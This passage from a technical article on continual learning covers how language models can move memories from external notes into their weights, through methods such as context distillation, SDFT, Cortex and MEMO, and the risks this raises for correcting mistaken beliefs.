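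A developer could avoid the selection problem by letting every memory affect every answer, but then the memories would interfere with each other again. When Pan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters one after another and merged each into the main weights, the model answered fewer than 1% of questions correctly, and often recalled the latest event whatever the question was. O'Neill and colleagues' results show that better training material can preserve much more in shared weights, but after learning 20 facts, their model still answered only 46% of questions about earlier ones correctly.

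## Storing memories first and training them into the weights later

Facts are easier to combine when they are trained into shared weights than when they are stored separately, but they are also easier to lose. Defenders of the fourth view respond by using external memory to record new information at once and occasional training to move the lasting part of it into the weights later. On Thursday, the assistant in Hamburg would read the note about Izmir, and a month later it might be able to answer questions about the move without the note.

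### Fast and slow learning in the brain

This view draws on neuroscience. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain this pattern with two learning systems. A new memory first depends on changed connections in the hippocampal system. Each time the hippocampus reactivates that memory in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, the connections there change a little. Old memories depend on the sum of these changes.

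The neocortex learns slowly because its memories share connections, so learning one quickly would damage the others, much as fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting in a language model. McClelland and Goddard's *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex* describes how the hippocampus avoids this damage by mixing replays of new episodes with ongoing experience. Mixing the two also lets the neocortex generalise. In the mathematical model in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, the neocortex learns over many replays to predict the activity of some neurons from that of others, for example the neurons for "bird" from those for wings and flight.

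A supplier's move is a single event, so it contains no such pattern. But the neocortex doesn't always learn slowly. Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in 2016, and later work such as *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* says the neocortex can quickly learn a memory that fits a schema, a framework of related knowledge it already has. A new factory address fits a very familiar schema. The same paper says some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* notes that the hippocampus may also do some generalising, so the division of labour is less clear than it first seemed.

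The theory gives a good reason for adding a fast store to a network that learns slowly. It gives an AI system a weaker reason for later training the stored memories into the weights, because software can keep notes word for word indefinitely.

### The Dagstuhl proposal

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from an October 2025 meeting of continual learning researchers at Dagstuhl, Germany, proposes an agent with a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory that persists between tasks. While dealing with users, the agent writes and retrieves memories without changing the core model. During quiet periods, once enough experience has built up, it trains the core model by replaying stored memories, and condenses or deletes some of them.

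Dorovatas and colleagues argue that neither stored memories nor weight updates are enough alone. A frozen model with a growing memory store becomes expensive to run, performs worse as its context gets longer, and can't adapt to deep changes in its work. Constant training, on the other hand, makes a model forget what it learned earlier. Training less often reduces the opportunities for updates to do damage, though they accept that some risk remains.

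The paper proposes that training should give the core model "higher-level generalization" rather than make it memorise the store. For instance, after several suppliers had moved, the assistant might learn that a move usually affects customs, insurance and travel, while each supplier's current address stayed in a note. It would then have a reason to look up addresses when planning a travel budget. This would help with the missed searches more than training in the address itself, because the same habit would help with the next move. But the paper reports no experiments and leaves open how a system should decide what to train and when.

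### Context distillation

The most direct way to turn a note into a weight update is context distillation. A model with the note in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without the note is the student:

1. The software gives both copies the same question, but shows the note only to the teacher.
2. One of the copies writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, both copies compute a probability for every possible next token.
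4. The software changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where v runs over the possible tokens. The training loss adds this up over the answer:

L = Σₜ KL( p(· | note, question, tokens before t) ‖ p(· | question, tokens before t) )

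Suppose the answer has reached the words "The engineer will fly to". With the note, the teacher gives "Izmir" a probability of 0.9, "Rotterdam" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. The student starts with 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. Treating "everything else" as a single token, the divergence is

0.9 log(0.9/0.01) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.80) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.19) ≈ 3.84

If training moves the student to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

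Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the note itself, but distillation can use any prompt, such as "Draft next year's travel budget". The software gives the teacher the note along with the prompt, so no search has to connect the two. The teacher works out what the note implies for the budget, and the student learns to write a similar budget without seeing the note.

However, the student learns only from the software's questions. It also learns the teacher's oversights. In the InMind tests, GPT-5-mini sometimes failed to use facts in its context, and a student trained on such answers would learn to overlook those facts too.

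### Guessing the implications

Someone therefore has to supply questions or texts that bring out what a note implies. In SEAL, the method introduced by *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model reads a passage, writes its own training text, such as a list of implications, and trains on it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for texts that led to correct answers after the update.

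In the original method, people design the instruction for generating implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) has the model write its own instructions instead. Either way, the reward depends on the questions used to test the updated model. If those questions cover only the passage, training does little to encourage the model to write about more distant implications.

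Given only the note about Izmir, a model could easily write that the parts now travel further, that shipments need a customs declaration and that the insurance covers the wrong route. It would also need the note about factory inspections to write that the engineer's flights will cost more. The system therefore has to choose which old notes to show with each new one, because there are soon too many combinations to try them all.

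Preparing implications in advance has an advantage over search, because the system can spend hours on it. The experiments on synthetic document finetuning showed that varied training texts don't have to cover every future task. But if the generator leaves out travel, the training data may still have little effect on how the system handles travel budgets.

### Learning from one's own corrected answers

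*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a version of context distillation in which the student writes the answers used for training. The teacher is given a worked example or source text and assigns probabilities to each token the student wrote. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, while ordinary fine-tuning only shows it someone else's good answers.

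To test this on new facts, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens, and they generated about five times as much text in questions and answers. They then asked direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

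| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning was 9 points behind SDFT on direct questions but 18 points behind on indirect ones, so the two methods differed more in how widely the model could use a fact than in whether it could repeat it. The indirect questions were still about disasters, though, and a question about aid suggests that subject much more strongly than a travel budget suggests a supplier. The comparison with retrieval also assumed a search that always found the right article. None of the new facts contradicted one the researchers had taught the model earlier. In the eight-method comparison, where facts did change, a modified version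 of SDFT failed to learn the changes.

SDFT also caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence, the model kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it got worse at each skill as soon as training moved to the next. It seems to matter that the student writes its own answers, because training on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher worked less well on a tool-use task.

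SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that makes good use of its context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored 4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

The student can also pick up the teacher's phrasing. Some trained models began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed the phrase. In an office assistant, the phrase might mislead the owner into looking for a note that the assistant hadn't read.

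### Consolidation, then dreaming

*Language Models Need Sleep* describes a Google method that separates keeping a memory from exploring what follows from it. The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Before a fast block changes, the software adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. The model as it was before the change acts as the teacher, and the model with the changed fast block and the new weights is the student. The software trains only the new weights until the student behaves like the teacher. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewards the student for completing the teacher's texts much as the teacher did. Behrouz and colleagues call the whole process consolidation.

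The model then enters a phase called dreaming, which trains its weights, unlike the product features of the same name. The model writes practice texts about the new material. While it writes, the software switches on an extra, randomly chosen part of the network to bring in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model receives a reward for texts that improve a copy's answers, as in SEAL.

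Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, without showing the model the passages at test time. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, best version | 48.9 | 46.2 |
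| Same version without random parts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Same version without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain, so the practice texts mattered much more than the new way of storing what they taught. The advantage over SEAL after 200 passages is about 29 of the 974 questions. SQuAD mostly tests recall, because each question asks about one passage that contains the answer. The random parts were meant to reveal hidden connections between different kinds of knowledge, but this test couldn't show whether they did. The test also didn't include passages that contradicted each other.

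On a small set of abstract visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. SEAL made five attempts at each of eight puzzles. If the sleep method did the same, it succeeded on three more of the 40 attempts than SEAL did. Without reinforcement learning, SEAL succeeded only 20% of the time, which suggests that a model has to learn which training texts are worth writing.

There is better evidence that consolidation helps a model keep what it has learned. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate two languages they had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while a model that relied on its context alone lost most of its progress.

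### Additions and revisions in Cortex

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, try to measure directly how much of a text's benefit survives when the text is gone. They define the consolidation rate as

(score after training, without the text − original score) / (original model's score with the text − original score)

Suppose the assistant handles 10% of supplier tasks correctly without the note and 90% with it. If it handles 70% correctly after training, still without the note, then training has produced 60 of the 80 percentage points that the note added, and the rate is 60/80, or 75%. A second measure, the retention rate, compares the assistant's performance before and after training on everything that training shouldn't change.

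Cortex first has the model write questions that the text might help answer, then answer them with the text in view. It then trains new weights so that the model gives the same answers without the text. This training matches the model's token probabilities, and its internal signals at every layer, to those it produces with the text in view. One version, Synaptic, adds low-rank changes to existing matrices, as LoRA does. The other, Structural, adds a few new units to each layer. Both leave the old weights frozen.

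The tests cover new information, changed facts and information the model should stop giving. For new information, Zhang and colleagues used 150 programming problems and the documentation of 15 recently released Python packages. After training on all the packages together, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 66–74% of the benefit of reading the documentation, compared with 41% for another distillation method. It kept 98–99% of its other abilities. The problems required the model to write and debug working code, so they tested whether it could apply what it had learned. But a problem about a package is a strong hint about which documentation is relevant.

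The same model was taught 50 changed facts in sequence. The Structural method ended with a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The best older editing method, ROME, had a consolidation rate of 28.5%.

These averages hide the result that matters most for belief integration:

| Version | Direct questions | Questions needing a further inference |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 95.3% | 49.4% |
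| Synaptic | 95.6% | 30.7% |

The two versions recalled the new facts equally well, but one drew correct inferences from them much more often. Forgetting explains little of this difference, because the success rates for inference were already 52.4% and 36.1% immediately after each fact was taught. How a system writes a fact into the weights can therefore affect integration in ways that a recall test would not detect. Even the better version failed on about half of these inferences, and such questions usually still name the subject of the changed fact.

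Cortex also relies on replay to prevent forgetting. It keeps the old practice questions and, before each update, has the current model answer them again. With replay, accuracy on direct and reworded questions about the first 25 facts stayed above 96% after 25 later updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for Structural and 8.0% for Synaptic, even though the weights that stored the old facts were frozen; new weights can still change the signals that reach the frozen ones.

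Zhang and colleagues chose 50 facts that were compatible with one another, so no later fact corrected an earlier one. The test therefore doesn't show whether replaying old questions would bring back outdated answers.

They also suggest that weights might help with connections that a search would miss, because a fact in the weights can influence the early steps of the model's reasoning before anything has identified it as relevant. They leave open whether this gives weights an advantage, since a model may fail to recall or combine what it has stored, and repeated searches can also find indirect connections.

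### Forms between notes and shared weights

Some methods train a memory but keep it separate from the main model. Cartridges, one of the eight methods compared earlier, trains its block of internal signals on generated conversations about a document. The block takes up much less space than the full text, but something still has to choose which block to load.

Memory Decoder removes that choice. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, start with a retriever that finds similar passages and turns them into probabilities for the next token. They train a small model to imitate those probabilities, using a KL loss, and then mix its output with that of an unchanged larger model:

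p(next token) = α × p(memory model) + (1 − α) × p(main model)

The memory now affects every token without a search. In one example, the main model assigned the surname in "Derek Jacobi" a probability of 0.12%, while the memory model assigned it 68.94%. A memory model with half a billion parameters helped models with up to 72 billion predict medical, financial and legal text better. Cao and colleagues also ran tests on nine language tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, but they didn't test whether a particular fact affected answers to distantly related questions. Because the two models combine only their final probabilities, the main model can't reason from a fact until the fact has appeared in the text.

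In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a memory model, which the main model then queries, on an unusually thorough set of synthetic questions. A generator extracts stated and implied facts from each document, combines related ones, and rewrites any question that makes no sense on its own. It then writes questions that describe a person or thing without naming it, partly to counter the reversal curse. Finally, it looks for connections between documents, such as several clues to one identity or a property that two things share.

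With Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, MeMo answered 53.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly, compared with 26.6% for the best retrieval system. On two other sets of questions that required combining documents, it led the best retrieval system by only 0.3 and 3.2 percentage points. In the same study, with a smaller main model, Cartridges answered at most 8.6% of questions correctly on any of the three sets.

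MeMo's tests go well beyond recalling single facts, but each question still asks for a definite piece of information. To plan the travel budget, the main model would have to query the factory's location without being prompted to. The generator also looks for connections only within groups of documents chosen in advance, so the notes about inspections and about Izmir would need to be in the same group. Quek and colleagues didn't test conflicting versions of a fact.

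A trained memory also has limited room. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters of different sizes to reproduce texts exactly. Over a wide range, the reduction in loss followed the rule

reduction = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

where r is the adapter's rank, a measure of its size, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other terms are constants fitted to each model and kind of text. Larger adapters learned more, and longer texts were harder to learn.

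A low average loss doesn't guarantee exact recall. If a model always picks its most likely token, a probability above 0.5 guarantees the right choice. Suppose 99 tokens of a 100-token text have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3. The average loss is only about 0.02, but the model may get that one token wrong, and then everything after it. Xu and colleagues improved recall by concentrating training on such tokens. With adapters of rank 16, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 70.7% of the entries in a phone book exactly, compared with 37.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They measured only verbatim recall, so their rule doesn't predict how far a belief will spread. But it suggests that customs codes and policy numbers are better left in notes, which keep every digit.

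### Finding and removing a mistake

The main objection to training memories into the weights is that mistakes become harder to find and correct. Suppose the owner in Hamburg misunderstood an email. The supplier opened a second factory in Izmir, but the pump housings still come from Rotterdam, so the assistant's note is false. Dorovatas and colleagues themselves rate selective forgetting as easy for stored records and hard for memories spread across shared weights.

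A good method makes this problem worse. Cortex would turn the false note into many consistent questions and answers about deliveries, customs and travel. In the experiments on synthetic document finetuning, agreement among many training documents also made implanted beliefs strongest. The teacher treats the note as true, and the distillation loss doesn't check whether it is. Even if the owner later corrects the note, the assistant could go back to using Izmir whenever its search misses the correction.

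A correct note can also cause trouble if training removes its conditions. For example, "Order two weeks early until the customs problem is solved" is good advice in March, but if the practice questions never mention the customs problem, the student may learn to always order two weeks early.

If the system trains only on notes that have stood for several months and that later documents confirm, many mistakes will come to light before they are trained into the weights. Waiting this long fits the infrequent training that Dorovatas and colleagues recommend, but it delays any benefit from updating the weights, and mistakes that nobody notices can still be trained in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems will need reliable ways to validate experience before training on it.

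The developer could also keep the original notes and record which update used each one. If a note turned out to be false, the developer could go back to a version of the model from before that update and repeat the later training without the note. This is the most dependable remedy, but it can take a lot of computing time. Training one memory model on ten books and film scripts took about 48 hours on eight H100 processors, according to Quek and colleagues' figures.

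Keeping memories in separate modules would reduce retraining, since the developer could discard only the affected module. But it would lose some of the benefit of training on all the memories together. When Quek and colleagues trained two memory models on separate halves of the material and merged them, accuracy was 11 to 19 points lower than when they trained one model on everything.

The developer could also train the assistant on a correction. Cortex's results suggest that the assistant would then usually give the right city when asked, but would often fail to draw the right conclusions from it, so some of its plans might still assume the wrong city.

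The last option is to train the model to stop using the information. Zhang and colleagues tested this with instructions to refuse questions about ten well-known subjects. On GPT-OSS-20B, training reproduced 97–100% of the effect of having the instructions in the context, but the retention rate fell to 76–83%. Most of the damage was to knowledge about related subjects. An assistant trained this way to stop mentioning Izmir might also become less reliable about another supplier that is in Izmir. The false belief might also remain, because a model can learn to withhold an answer that its weights still contain.
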